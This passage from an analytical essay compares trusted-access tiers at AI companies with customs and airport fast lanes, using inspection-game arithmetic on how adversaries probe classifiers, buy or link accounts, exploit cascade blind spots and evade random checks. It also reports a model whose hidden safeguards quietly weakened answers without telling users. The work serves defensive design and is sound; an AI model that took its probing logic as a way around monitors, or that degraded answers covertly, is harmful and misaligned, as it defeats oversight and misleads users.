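Probing helps the most cautious attackers who would still consider an attack. Someone who insists on a 50% chance of success would attack only after a trial run went well.

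Even at a threshold of 25%, the terrorist has a reason to probe. He has that threshold if he gains 1 from success and loses 1/3 from failure. Attacking without a trial run is then worth 0.41 − 0.59 / 3 = 0.21 on average, while probing first is worth 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2 / 3) = 0.29. He succeeds less often when he probes, but he avoids attempts that aren't worth the risk.

A group is more likely than a lone attacker to include someone the system rates low-risk. If the ratings are independent, the chance that the system rates all five members high-risk is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. There is a 92% chance that at least one is rated low-risk, so the attack succeeds 0.92 × 80% = 74% of the time.

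| Members who can probe | Chance that at least one is low-risk | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

With just two members, a group that probes is more likely to succeed than one that doesn't, which has a 41% chance. But Martonosi and Barnett doubted that members' ratings would be independent, because that would mean the intelligence services couldn't recognize connections between dangerous people. Extra members help the group less if the authorities can connect them. If the system links all five members and gives them the same rating, the chance of success falls back to 32%.

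### Better checks for everyone

Martonosi and Barnett also asked which improvement would stop the most attacks. If random searches are rare, the chance of catching an attacker is roughly

*Q* = *p*₁ + *C* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

They guessed that *C* and *p*₂ were each about 50% and *p*₁ about 20%, which makes *Q* 35%. Improving standard screening by five points would raise *Q* to 40%, provided the closer search improved equally. Getting the same result would take ten points from the closer search alone, or about 17 from the profile's ability to pick out terrorists. Improving standard screening helps most per point because everyone goes through it.

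Baseline screening matters even more after a successful probe, because the attacker then has a low rating. That makes *C* zero, so without random searches *Q* equals *p*₁. Chakrabarti and Strauss also favored better checks for everyone. In their example, raising the standard check's catch rate from 25% to 40% raises the overall catch rate under random selection from 29% to 42.8%.

Deterrence can multiply the benefit of better detection. Martonosi and Barnett assumed that groups' thresholds were spread evenly between 25% and 75%. When *Q* is 35%, an attack has a 65% chance of success, which is enough for 80% of groups to attack. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.8 × 65% = 52%. When *Q* is 40%, only 70% of groups attack and 60% of attacks succeed, so the overall chance falls to 42%. Raising detection by five percentage points has cut successful attacks by ten. Martonosi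 and Barnett stressed that they were guessing at the inputs and weren't making policy recommendations.

Improving detection by a point also costs more in some settings than in others. An airport has to buy better metal detectors for every checkpoint, while an AI company can retrain a classifier that already covers all its traffic. Retraining may be much cheaper, but a stricter classifier can also block more harmless requests from every user.

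### How cheap is another account?

On an AI service, accounts take the place of group members, and software can create them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed and criminal hackers who use automated registration and pools of accounts to get anonymous access to premium models. Some fund their work partly by abusing free trials. One China-linked group tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, a method that gives some protection against bans.

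Other people sell access to AI. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), based on several months of research at Okta, a login security company, reports that some sellers charge 70% to 90% less than the normal price. Many use fake accounts to collect free credits, including startup credits, which go up to $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google. One reseller accidentally exposed data that showed nearly 900 active users. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports more than half a dozen such services and describes them as a fraction of the market.

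Kirk also describes an AI video company with a free trial, where Okta logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. Kirk does not say how many succeeded, but the volume shows how easy it is to try.

Adversaries can also buy stolen accounts. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and posted on Telegram in August 2026, and found thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI services. According to Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, sellers offer bulk discounts and money-back guarantees. One victim organization ran up a bill of nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud, and Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that another lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key.

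A stolen account may be more useful to an adversary than a new one because it comes with its owner's history. Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to the safeguards on its Opus models to reduce false positives. If a long record of honest use leads to fewer blocks, someone who steals the account will also face fewer blocks.

Neither Kirk nor the Google group gives an example of anyone selling an account approved for cybersecurity or biology work. The markets they describe are for paid access and free credit, so we can't use them to estimate the cost of entering a trusted tier, which is *k* in the earlier rule for how far two tiers can differ. Okta hasn't yet seen passkeys, a login method that resists phishing, used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But a thief who steals a session is already logged in, so a strict check at login can't keep them out.

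### What does a block reveal?

Airport passengers can usually tell whether they were searched more closely. An AI service can reveal more or less than that. Anthropic shows Fable 5's fallback notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Developers who connect directly can also get the reason for the fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists three categories from the model's launch: cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

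An adversary can learn from the notice that a classifier blocked a request and roughly why, but not the score or how close it was to the threshold. If an answer comes without a notice, the adversary can't tell whether the first check passed the request or escalated it to a second check that let it through. The company can also review the conversation later.

Carnival Booth is hard to stop partly because airport screening rates the passenger, so an adversary can learn their rating by taking a trip unarmed, which is innocent. An AI service's rating depends in large part on the request itself. An adversary generally has to send something close to a harmful request to learn whether the company would catch it, and that leaves evidence. Ratings based on an account's history are closer to the airport case, since a borderline but legitimate request might reveal how lenient the company is toward that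 account.

Finding the more lenient of two tiers can also take many attempts. In the earlier two-tier example, the company catches 28% of attacks in the trusted tier and 48% in the standard tier. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), telling those rates apart takes about 90 harmful attempts in each tier, and the company would catch about 25 of them in the trusted tier and 43 in the standard tier. An adversary who needs only one success has little reason to measure the rates that carefully, and would do better to treat the first few attempts as real attacks rather than as tests.

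When Fable 5 came out in June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic wouldn't charge for a request that a classifier blocked before any reply. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks in some categories, including biology. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent and 10,000 of them cost $100, which is too little to stop a well-funded group from probing. Losing accounts probably matters more, especially accounts that took time or documents to obtain.

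### Can the company link accounts?

The best-documented case of adversaries using many AI accounts involves distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies trying to improve their own models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it.

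| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and signs of shared infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

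These accounts were not independent. Anthropic could link them through payments, timing and technical data, even when each request looked harmless. An ordinary request for data analysis becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. In Martonosi and Barnett's terms, a thousand accounts that a company can connect count as one member.

But the links took work to find. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to link. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but doesn't say how many of the 16 million exchanges took place before it noticed the campaigns.

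Anthropic says that fraudulent accounts most often come through educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, and that it has strengthened verification for all three. Free credit is one obvious attraction of the startup route. The security research route looks more like an attempt to enter a trusted tier, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those accounts faced fewer blocks or whether anyone had compared routes to find the most lenient.

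The case is therefore good evidence that adversaries can get thousands of accounts and that a company can connect many of them afterward, but weaker evidence that adversaries probe for low scrutiny. Anthropic is also the only source for the figures, and it used them to argue for export controls that it already supported. Campaigns whose accounts it failed to link wouldn't appear in its count.

### Does a gap stay open?

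Carnival Booth assumes that a passenger who gets through once will probably get through again. But an AI company can change its classifiers much more often than the Justice Department reviewed the CAPS profile. On June 30, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced a new classifier to block the bypass Amazon researchers had found.

That speed depended on someone reporting the problem. An adversary who finds a gap has good reason not to report it, so the company may notice the gap only when the adversary uses it. Suppose that each use carries a 5% chance that the company notices and closes the gap before the next. An adversary who needs one answer gets it on the first use. One who needs ten has a 0.95⁹ = 63% chance of getting them all, and one who needs 100 has a 0.6% chance. Quick fixes therefore protect well against distillation, which requires many answers, but poorly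 against someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

Adversaries also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new model can also have gaps that the previous one didn't, so even a group whose earlier method was blocked has a reason to keep probing.

Anthropic acknowledged at Fable 5's launch that it probably can't prevent every broad jailbreak. Its goal is to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Retaining traffic for 30 days helps, because when the company learns of a technique, it can search old conversations to find who else used it.

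### Should the company tell users about a flag?

If probing relies on feedback, a company could try to withhold it. Fable 5's hidden safeguards did this by weakening its answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or about 300 requests in every million, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

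When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained why it had used invisible safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its statement that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said that making them robust takes time, while invisible safeguards can target a narrower set of requests, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. But it now said that users should know what safeguards exist and why.

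Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company switched to a visible fallback on June 11, two days after launch. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This fits its original reasoning that once adversaries can see where a safeguard triggers, the company needs a wider margin around the requests it wants to block.

In Martonosi and Barnett's example, a terrorist who can't tell how the system rates him learns nothing from a trial run and has a 41% chance of success. If ratings are visible, the chance falls to 32% for someone who acts alone, because a high-risk rating deters him, but rises to 74% for a group of five with independent ratings. By this logic, a company loses little by telling verified users how it rates them, since each has one identity and would find another hard to get. Hiding ratings is more useful against people who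 can create many accounts that the company can't link.

The example leaves out honest users, who receive most of the flags when misuse is rare. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's visible safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Hiding those flags would have misled honest users, and Anthropic would have lost the reports of mistaken blocks that it uses to narrow its classifiers.

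Secrecy can also reduce trust in a company well beyond the requests it affects. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who called the hidden policy "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behavior. The policy was also not completely secret, because Anthropic had described it in its system card. Anyone who read the card knew that answers on the subject might be deliberately weak, and could check them against another source.

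A company can tell users that it blocked a request without revealing everything to an adversary. Anthropic's notices include the model that answered and, for developers, the category of the block, but not a score. A company can also review an exchange later without giving notice at the time, so an adversary who gets an answer can't be sure that nobody will examine it.

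## What happened when customs and airports created low-scrutiny lanes?

Customs and airport authorities have run low-scrutiny lanes for decades, so adversaries have had time to look for weaknesses. Most of the programs described here are American, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has published unusually detailed reviews of them. The lanes sped up travel and trade and let officers spend more time on people they knew less about, but smugglers also used them.

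Approved members can use a light lane to smuggle. Other smugglers can hide goods on an unwitting member or bribe an official. Authorities have also let people into the lane without vetting them. AI trusted access has a counterpart to each of these: an approved customer who misuses the model, a stolen account, a corrupt employee, and an automatic trust score that rates the wrong person as safe.

| Lane | Who could use it | What became lighter |
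|---|---|---|
| SENTRI (1995) | Travelers who passed background checks and an interview | Inspections at the US-Mexico border |
| C-TPAT (2001) | Companies that agreed to meet security standards | Cargo examinations |
| FAST (2002) | Approved truck drivers | Waits at the Mexican and Canadian borders |
| TSA PreCheck (2011) | Vetted travelers, and later many unvetted ones | Airport security screening |
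| De minimis exemption | Anyone sending goods worth $800 or less | Duties and paperwork |

### SENTRI and FAST

SENTRI gives frequent border crossers their own lanes at the US-Mexico border. According to GAO's *Trusted Travelers* (2014), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) requires applicants to pay a fee, provide personal data, and go through background checks and an interview with an officer. CBP then rechecks every member each day.

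Members get through inspection much faster. At the busiest crossing with SENTRI lanes, officers spent an average of 25 seconds on a member's car and 68 seconds on any other car. According to infotel.ca, members' cars make up 40% of those crossing at San Ysidro, near San Diego. At that share, inspecting 100 cars would take about 85 minutes, compared with 113 if each took 68 seconds, so the lane would save about a quarter of the officers' time.

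CBP estimated that its four trusted traveler programs, which include one for the Canadian border and one for airports, saved more than 270,000 officer hours in fiscal year 2013, worth about $15.5 million. Members also saved time, waiting on average at least 15 minutes less than ordinary drivers at 11 of 14 crossings with SENTRI lanes. The number of vehicles using the lanes rose from 5.9 million in 2009 to 12.6 million in 2013.

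FAST, the equivalent program for truck drivers, offered smaller benefits. Members had shorter waits than ordinary trucks at 12 of 15 crossings and longer waits at the other three. At all but one of the 12, they saved less than 15 minutes. CBP officials told GAO that the main benefit was going to the front of the line when an officer sent a truck for a closer inspection.

Members also seemed to break the rules less. Among travelers sent for a second, closer inspection, about 1 in 140 ordinary travelers had committed a violation, compared with fewer than 1 in 3,000 members. GAO warned that the two rates aren't directly comparable. Officers send people for a second inspection either at random or because something looks wrong, and until 2013 CBP picked members at random more often than other travelers. The gap could therefore arise even if members were no more honest. Suppose one driver in 3,000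 is smuggling in both groups. Random checks would find a smuggler one time in 3,000, while checks on suspicious-looking drivers would find one in 140 if those drivers were about 21 times as likely as the average driver to be smuggling. Members probably are more honest, given the background checks and what they stand to lose, but we can't tell from these figures how much more.

Vetting was uneven. In 2012, one enrollment center rejected 0.2% of SENTRI applicants and another 13.6%. Differences between applicants may explain some of the gap, but GAO also watched interviews at three centers and found that two didn't consistently follow CBP's procedures. Officers didn't have to record what they had asked, so supervisors couldn't check the interviews.

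Many of the people CBP excluded had the decision reversed on appeal. From 2009 to 2013, an ombudsman reviewed 24,363 appeals from people who had been refused membership in any of the four programs or had lost it, and reversed about 43% of the decisions, or more than 10,000. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all exclusions was probably below 43%. In late 2013, an appeal took about five months.

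### Members who smuggled, and members who didn't know

Some members of trusted traveler programs do smuggle. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Cartels Coerce Trusted Traveler to Transport 20 Pounds of Cocaine* describes how officers at a commuter crossing in El Paso seized 19.7 pounds of cocaine from an enrolled traveler. CBP guards against this mainly with occasional closer inspections and the threat of expulsion. Officials told GAO that losing the benefit is one of the most effective deterrents. CBP also issues a press release whenever it catches a member smuggling in a dedicated lane, unless that would compromise an investigation.

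None of this deters a smuggler who uses somebody else's membership. In a KPBS (2013) report, the head of a local chamber of commerce said that criminals followed SENTRI members to learn their routines. They used magnets to attach drugs to the underside of a member's car in Mexico, then collected the drugs after the member had parked in the United States. Members were useful to smugglers because they crossed often and on a regular schedule, and met little scrutiny.

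A ring working between Ciudad Juárez and El Paso smuggled marijuana in the trunks of unsuspecting drivers' cars. According to WVIA's *At Border, Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler* (2011), it tracked Ford cars and copied their keys. Mexican police found about 100 pounds of marijuana in the trunk of an El Paso schoolteacher's car, and she spent more than a month in a Juárez jail. KUT's *El Paso Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler* reports that prosecutors raised the charge from possession to intent to export. They dropped the case after the FBI uncovered the scheme. One man later pleaded guilty to conspiring to import more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana over a little more than a year, and ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers* reports that he received 20 years.

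The magnets reappeared in San Diego in early 2015. Fox News (2016) counted four incidents within weeks, all involving SENTRI drivers. One driver noticed strange containers under his car while buying gas in California and called the police because he thought they might be a bomb. The containers held 13 pounds of heroin, which had already passed through border inspection. KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border* covered the same cases.

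Hijacking a member changes the smuggler's payoffs. If he drives the car himself and faces a penalty worth four times the gain, a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter him, as in the basic inspection game. If an innocent commuter is driving, the smuggler risks little more than the drugs. If the drugs are worth a quarter of the gain, CBP would have to catch more than 80% of shipments to deter him. The background check doesn't help, because the commuter passes it honestly.

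CBP responded by no longer requiring SENTRI members to display the window decals that made their cars easy to spot, a change the chamber of commerce had lobbied for. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, had also warned drivers about the tactic. Members still had to do much of the guarding against it themselves, and many didn't. One who crosses at least weekly told inewsource (2023) that he knew about the problem but didn't usually worry about it. Experts told the outlet that such cases are rare. That is probably right, given millions of crossings a year, although successful deliveries are hard to count because they don't lead to a victim being jailed or a news story.

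### Trusted traders

C-TPAT, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, applies the same idea to companies. It began in November 2001, when the main fear was that terrorists might hide a weapon in a shipping container. Importers, carriers, customs brokers and others agree to meet security standards, such as using tamper-resistant seals and screening employees. In return, CBP may lower the risk scores of their shipments, which makes them less likely to be examined.

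The program has three tiers. CBP certifies new members after reviewing their paperwork, validates them once its specialists confirm that their security practices meet the standards, and moves them to the top tier if those practices exceed the standards. Members' risk scores may fall further with each tier.

GAO has repeatedly criticized the checks behind these tiers. *Cargo Security* (2005) criticized CBP for granting benefits to companies it had not yet validated, and found weaknesses in the validation process. *Supply Chain Security* (2008) found that CBP had improved the program but still had trouble verifying members' practices. *Supply Chain Security* (2017) reported that a 2015 software update had begun changing the dates in members' records, which made it harder for staff to keep up with validations.

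GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on what members did with their status. The program had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, and members brought in more than half of US cargo imports by value in fiscal year 2023. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, about 480 members (about 4%) were involved in an estimated 2,200 security incidents, such as drug or counterfeit seizures, which made up about 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain.

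The 1% figure is less impressive than it sounds because express parcel carriers accounted for 81% of all incidents, and much of C-TPAT concerns other kinds of cargo. If none of the members' incidents involved express parcels, members would account for about 5% of the remaining 41,000 incidents. The count also leaves out incidents that field offices found or that members reported themselves. However, it could overstate members' wrongdoing in other ways. An airline or broker handles other companies' goods and may not know what is inside, and some incidents may appear more than once because staff made a separate entry for each member involved.

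CBP's guidance requires an investigation, called a post-incident analysis, after every incident involving a member. Staff completed 35 of these analyses, covering less than 2% of the incidents. Officials said the guidance was out of date and that they decided case by case whether to do an analysis.

One air carrier shows where that can lead:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | CBP seizes prescription drugs linked to the carrier and decides not to investigate, without recording why |
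| Until October 2023 | 37 more incidents, followed by suspension |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Three more incidents during the suspension |
| April 2024 | CBP reinstates the carrier, which has another incident the same day |
| April to September 2024 | 76 incidents in total after reinstatement, with no record of further action |

Some of the increase after reinstatement may come from better record-keeping. Around fiscal year 2024, the program began logging small trademark violations and seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and recorded incidents involving members roughly quadrupled. But CBP had already missed 37 chances to act under the old rules, and the threat of losing the benefit can't deter much when revocation is this slow.

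CBP's poor records made consistent enforcement difficult. GAO examined 166 records of suspensions and removals and found that about 60% lacked at least one piece of information. In 30 instances, CBP appeared to have entered the same suspension more than once. The law requires CBP to review the program's security standards every year, but CBP first updated them in 2020, 19 years after the program began. DHS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting clear criteria for when to suspend a member.

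### Filling the PreCheck lane

TSA PreCheck shows how a low-scrutiny lane can grow when the authority running it has reasons to enlarge it. Passengers in the program can keep on their shoes, belts and light jackets, and leave laptops and liquids in their bags. TSA began the program in October 2011 with frequent fliers from two airlines and members of CBP's trusted traveler programs. It later added groups such as judges and military personnel. In December 2013, it opened the program to anyone who could pass a fingerprint-based background check.

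GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014) found that TSA's PreCheck program grew slowly at first. TSA wanted a quarter of passengers to be eligible for lighter screening by the end of 2013 and half by the end of 2014. The number of passengers using the PreCheck lanes rose from about 2 million in September 2013 to 7.6 million in October and 12.3 million in December, mostly because TSA opened lanes at more airports and let in people who had never applied.

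TSA let passengers who had not enrolled in PreCheck use its lanes in two ways. Under automated risk assessment, a computer used information TSA already had to score every passenger on participating airlines for each flight. Passengers rated low-risk could receive a PreCheck boarding pass. TSA knew that the scores could miss an unknown terrorist, so it randomly sent some eligible passengers to standard screening, more often those whose combination of data suggested higher risk. Under Managed Inclusion, TSA chose ordinary passengers at the airport when the PreCheck lane was quiet. It had a practical reason to do this, since an empty lane wastes staff and makes the standard lines longer.

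A passenger went through Managed Inclusion in several steps:

1. An officer held a device, typically an iPad, that randomly directed passengers to the standard or the PreCheck lane. Passengers whom TSA had already marked as high-risk weren't eligible.
2. Behavior detection officers watched those in the PreCheck line for signs of danger and could send them back to standard screening.
3. A dog sniffed passengers for explosives. At airports without dogs, officers instead swabbed some passengers' hands for traces.
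4. Passengers walked through a metal detector, which picked a few at random for another check.

TSA argued that this was safer than standard screening because passengers were more likely to be checked for explosives. It had tested each layer separately and judged each effective. But it had not tested the whole process, even though its own experts had recommended doing so in January 2013.

Testing each layer of airport screening separately can't show how well the layers work together, because that depends on whether they miss the same attackers. The same is true of an AI company's two classifiers. The airport layers also have to operate as designed, and in early 2014 some airports didn't always meet the requirements for swabbing hands. GAO had already concluded that TSA hadn't shown that behavior detection officers could reliably identify dangerous passengers.

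TSA estimated that its risk-based programs would save $100 million in fiscal year 2015, mostly by needing about 1,440 fewer full-time staff. However, its performance goal measured how many passengers received lighter screening, not how many threats the lane let through. An agency can meet such a goal by loosening the lane's entry requirements.

### The felon with a PreCheck boarding pass

On June 29, 2014, an airport security officer recognized a traveler from news coverage. The traveler, a former member of a domestic terrorist group, had served years in prison for murder and explosives offenses, but had a boarding pass marked for PreCheck, the TSA's expedited screening. A whistleblower reported the case, and the DHS Office of Inspector General published its findings in *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015).

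The automated risk assessment had cleared the traveler for that flight. TSA could not show exactly how, because it deletes the assessment's records within seven days of travel. The traveler had not deceived anyone and had never applied. TSA would have rejected an application because the convictions were on its list of disqualifying crimes. Managed Inclusion wasn't responsible, since it applied only to passengers without the mark.

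The officer on duty knew that something was wrong and told a supervisor, who said to let the traveler through. Standard procedure allowed officers to increase screening if they could explain why a person might be a threat, but this officer thought that only supervisors and behavior specialists could redirect someone who wasn't acting suspiciously. Because the supervisor let the traveler through, TSA had no incident report. This was a classification error, not an attack, but the low-scrutiny lane still let the traveler through after an officer had spotted the error.

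The Inspector General recommended that TSA reserve PreCheck for people it knew to belong to trusted groups. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or law enforcement agencies would have put the traveler on a watchlist if they had considered the person dangerous. The Inspector General replied that someone who isn't on a watchlist isn't necessarily low-risk. That objection seems right, because a watchlist identifies the few people the government suspects, and most people who aren't on it are unknown. TSA did agree to clarify when officers may send a PreCheck passenger to standard screening.

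TSA changed its position on the scoring later that year, after further criticism from the Inspector General and poor results in covert tests. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told a Senate committee that TSA had adjusted the algorithm, stopped using hand swabs for Managed Inclusion and limited the practice to airports with dogs. The number of people getting lighter screening fell by 20%. To compensate, TSA planned to increase enrollment on its lists of vetted travelers from about 9 million to 25 million. It still hadn't tested Managed Inclusion as a whole, but hoped to do so at ten airports later in 2016.

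Congress went further in October 2018 with a law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *PreCheck Program*, that gave TSA 18 months to limit PreCheck lanes to members of trusted traveler programs, with a few exceptions. For instance, passengers TSA considers low-risk because of their age may use the lane if they are on a member's reservation. The law also required TSA to make enrollment easier. Together, these measures keep the lane busy by vetting more people rather than guessing who is safe. Lighter screening for trusted travelers survived the reform, and GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs* (2024) lists PreCheck among five programs still operating.

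### Parcels worth $800 or less

The largest low-scrutiny lane by number of items, the de minimis exemption, had no vetting. It let goods worth $800 or less enter the United States without duties or certain taxes, and with little paperwork. The exemption was sensible because collecting a few dollars on a small parcel can cost more than it brings in. Congress raised the limit from $200 to $800 in 2016, just before online shopping from Chinese retailers took off. CBP counted about 140 million such shipments in fiscal year 2015 and more than 1.3 billion in 2024.

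A smuggler could simply send a small parcel with a harmless description and a low declared value, without needing a false identity or a member to exploit. The exemption also suited fentanyl, which is so potent that a small package of ingredients can make many doses. In 2024, Reuters reporters described spending about $3,600 online on chemicals and equipment that could have produced $3 million worth of fentanyl.

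CBP's seizure figures suggest the same thing but are easy to misread. The White House said that de minimis shipments accounted for 98% of narcotics seizures from cargo in fiscal year 2024. That percentage is based on the number of seizures, not their weight, so a gram in an envelope counts as much as a ton in a container. Small parcels also made up most cargo entries, so they would account for most seizures even if they were no more likely than other cargo to contain drugs. The figures also leave out seizures from vehicles at the Mexican border, which include much of the fentanyl that CBP finds.

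President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and suspended it for the rest of the world from August 29. Dozens of foreign postal services stopped sending parcels to the United States because they had no way to collect the duties, and the Universal Postal Union reported that postal traffic to the country fell by about 80% within a week. In January 2026, GAO noted that the suspension still applied, except for certain articles. Congress has also passed a law that repeals the exemption for commercial shipments from July 2027.

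Suspending the exemption makes senders pay duty and provide more information, which can help CBP decide which parcels to open but doesn't necessarily mean it opens more of them. A seller of fentanyl ingredients can easily pay the duty on a falsely described package, because the duty is trivial compared with the profit. The suspension may therefore do more to raise revenue and protect domestic retailers than to stop drugs, unless CBP uses the extra information well.

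### Officials who open a lane of their own

Corrupt officials can create a low-scrutiny lane where the rules provide none. In *Two CBP Officers Plead Guilty to Allowing Drugs to Enter the U.S*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California reports that two officers admitted telling a drug trafficking organization, in a secret emoji code, which lanes they would be working in and when. The traffickers then sent cars full of drugs to those lanes. Risk scores or background checks on travelers would not have helped, because the officers responsible for stopping the drugs were letting them through.

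Individual prosecutions don't reveal how common this is. In *Corruption in Customs* (2023), Chalendar, Fernandes and colleagues found a way to detect it from ordinary records at Madagascar's main port. The rules required the customs computer system to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. Declarations filed by any one customs broker, who acts for importers, should therefore go to each available inspector about as often as expected by chance. If one broker keeps getting the same inspector, somebody may be manipulating the assignment.

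The method can show that declarations were not assigned randomly, even if nobody knows what was in the containers or catches anyone taking a bribe. Suppose ten inspectors are equally available and a broker files 200 declarations. Under random assignment, each inspector should get about 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. If one inspector gets 60, that is over nine standard deviations above the average, which chance alone would almost never produce.

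Chalendar and colleagues found that the declarations that departed from random assignment carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to call them fraudulent and cleared them faster. This doesn't fit the innocent explanation that managers sent difficult declarations to an inspector who specialized in them, since a specialist should have found more fraud and taken longer. The researchers estimated that the scheme lost the government about 3% of all the taxes it collected at the port, and that a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the loss.

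Customs then had an outside party assign the inspectors. This disrupted the suspicious pairings, which supported the researchers' diagnosis, but it didn't end the corruption. The people involved soon found a new way to manipulate which inspector handled a declaration.

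## What does random checking add to targeting?

Adding random checks to targeted ones means that an adversary who finds the most lenient tier still runs some risk of being caught there. Random checks can also reveal kinds of violation that the risk model rates as harmless because they are new to it.

Random checks can leave no tier safe for violators, but only if adversaries can't predict which requests will be checked, as in any mixed strategy. The checks deter more people if they know about them. Random checks can also find new kinds of violation, even if the authority keeps the checks secret, but the check has to recognize the violation and someone has to update the model afterward. Random samples can also help measure what the targeting misses.

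Randomly checking a small share does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. In the earlier airport example, a terrorist whose trial run had gone well had an 80% chance of success. If the airport also searched 10% of low-risk passengers at random, the chance would fall only to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 15% = 73.5%. The random searches would also make trial runs less reliable, because one low-risk person in ten would be searched and might wrongly conclude that the system had rated them dangerous.

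### A blind spot in an AI cascade

Suppose the first-stage classifier in an AI cascade misses one type of harmful request entirely, so the second check never sees it. The company then starts to escalate 5% of unflagged traffic at random, and the second check catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it. The chance of catching any one attempt is

0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%

If attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one out of *n* is 1 − 0.955ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the second check has the same blind spot and catches none of these requests.

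| Attempts | Chance of at least one catch | If the second check may share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 37% | 18% |
| 50 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |

An adversary who plans 50 requests has a 90% chance of being caught at least once, but still gets about 19 answers on average if the company closes the account at the first catch. Someone who needs a single answer gets it 95.5% of the time. By the formula for the basic inspection game, the penalty would have to be about 21 times the gain to deter that person. Random escalation therefore works much better against long projects than against one dangerous question, as do quick fixes to a classifier.

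The average catch rate can hide a shared blind spot. In the last column, the second check catches 45% of these requests on average. Putting 45% into the formula gives a 68% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts, but the true chance is 45%, because repeating a request that the second check can't detect doesn't raise the chance of catching it. Two classifiers trained on the same examples of misuse could easily have the same gap, so at least part of the random sample should go to a different kind of check, such as a human reviewer.

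The calculation also assumes that the company can link the attempts. If the adversary sends each of the 50 requests from a separate account, the company still has a 90% chance of catching at least one, but each catch closes only one account. On average it catches about two and answers the other 48. If staff recognize the two as a new type of request, they can still retrain the first-stage classifier to flag requests of that type.

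Random checks add work and false positives. The probe in Anthropic's cascade escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so escalating 5% of the rest would raise the second stage's workload by about 86%, or roughly 47,000 extra checks per million requests. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the extra checks would produce about 470 false positives, compared with 10 in the earlier example of two checks in sequence. The error rate may be lower for requests that already look harmless. But at 1%, if 100 of the million requests were of the type the probe misses, the random checks would catch only four or five of them, and about 99% of the resulting flags would be wrong. A company might therefore prefer to review these flags later instead of blocking the requests, though by then the adversary would have the answer.

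### Random inspections of factories and workplaces

Some of the strongest evidence for targeting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator there to test the effect of more inspections. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual regime. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year, with a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator couldn't choose which plants got the extra visits.

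Inspections more than doubled, but the plants complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator concentrated heavily on those it expected to pollute the most. Some of these might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one.

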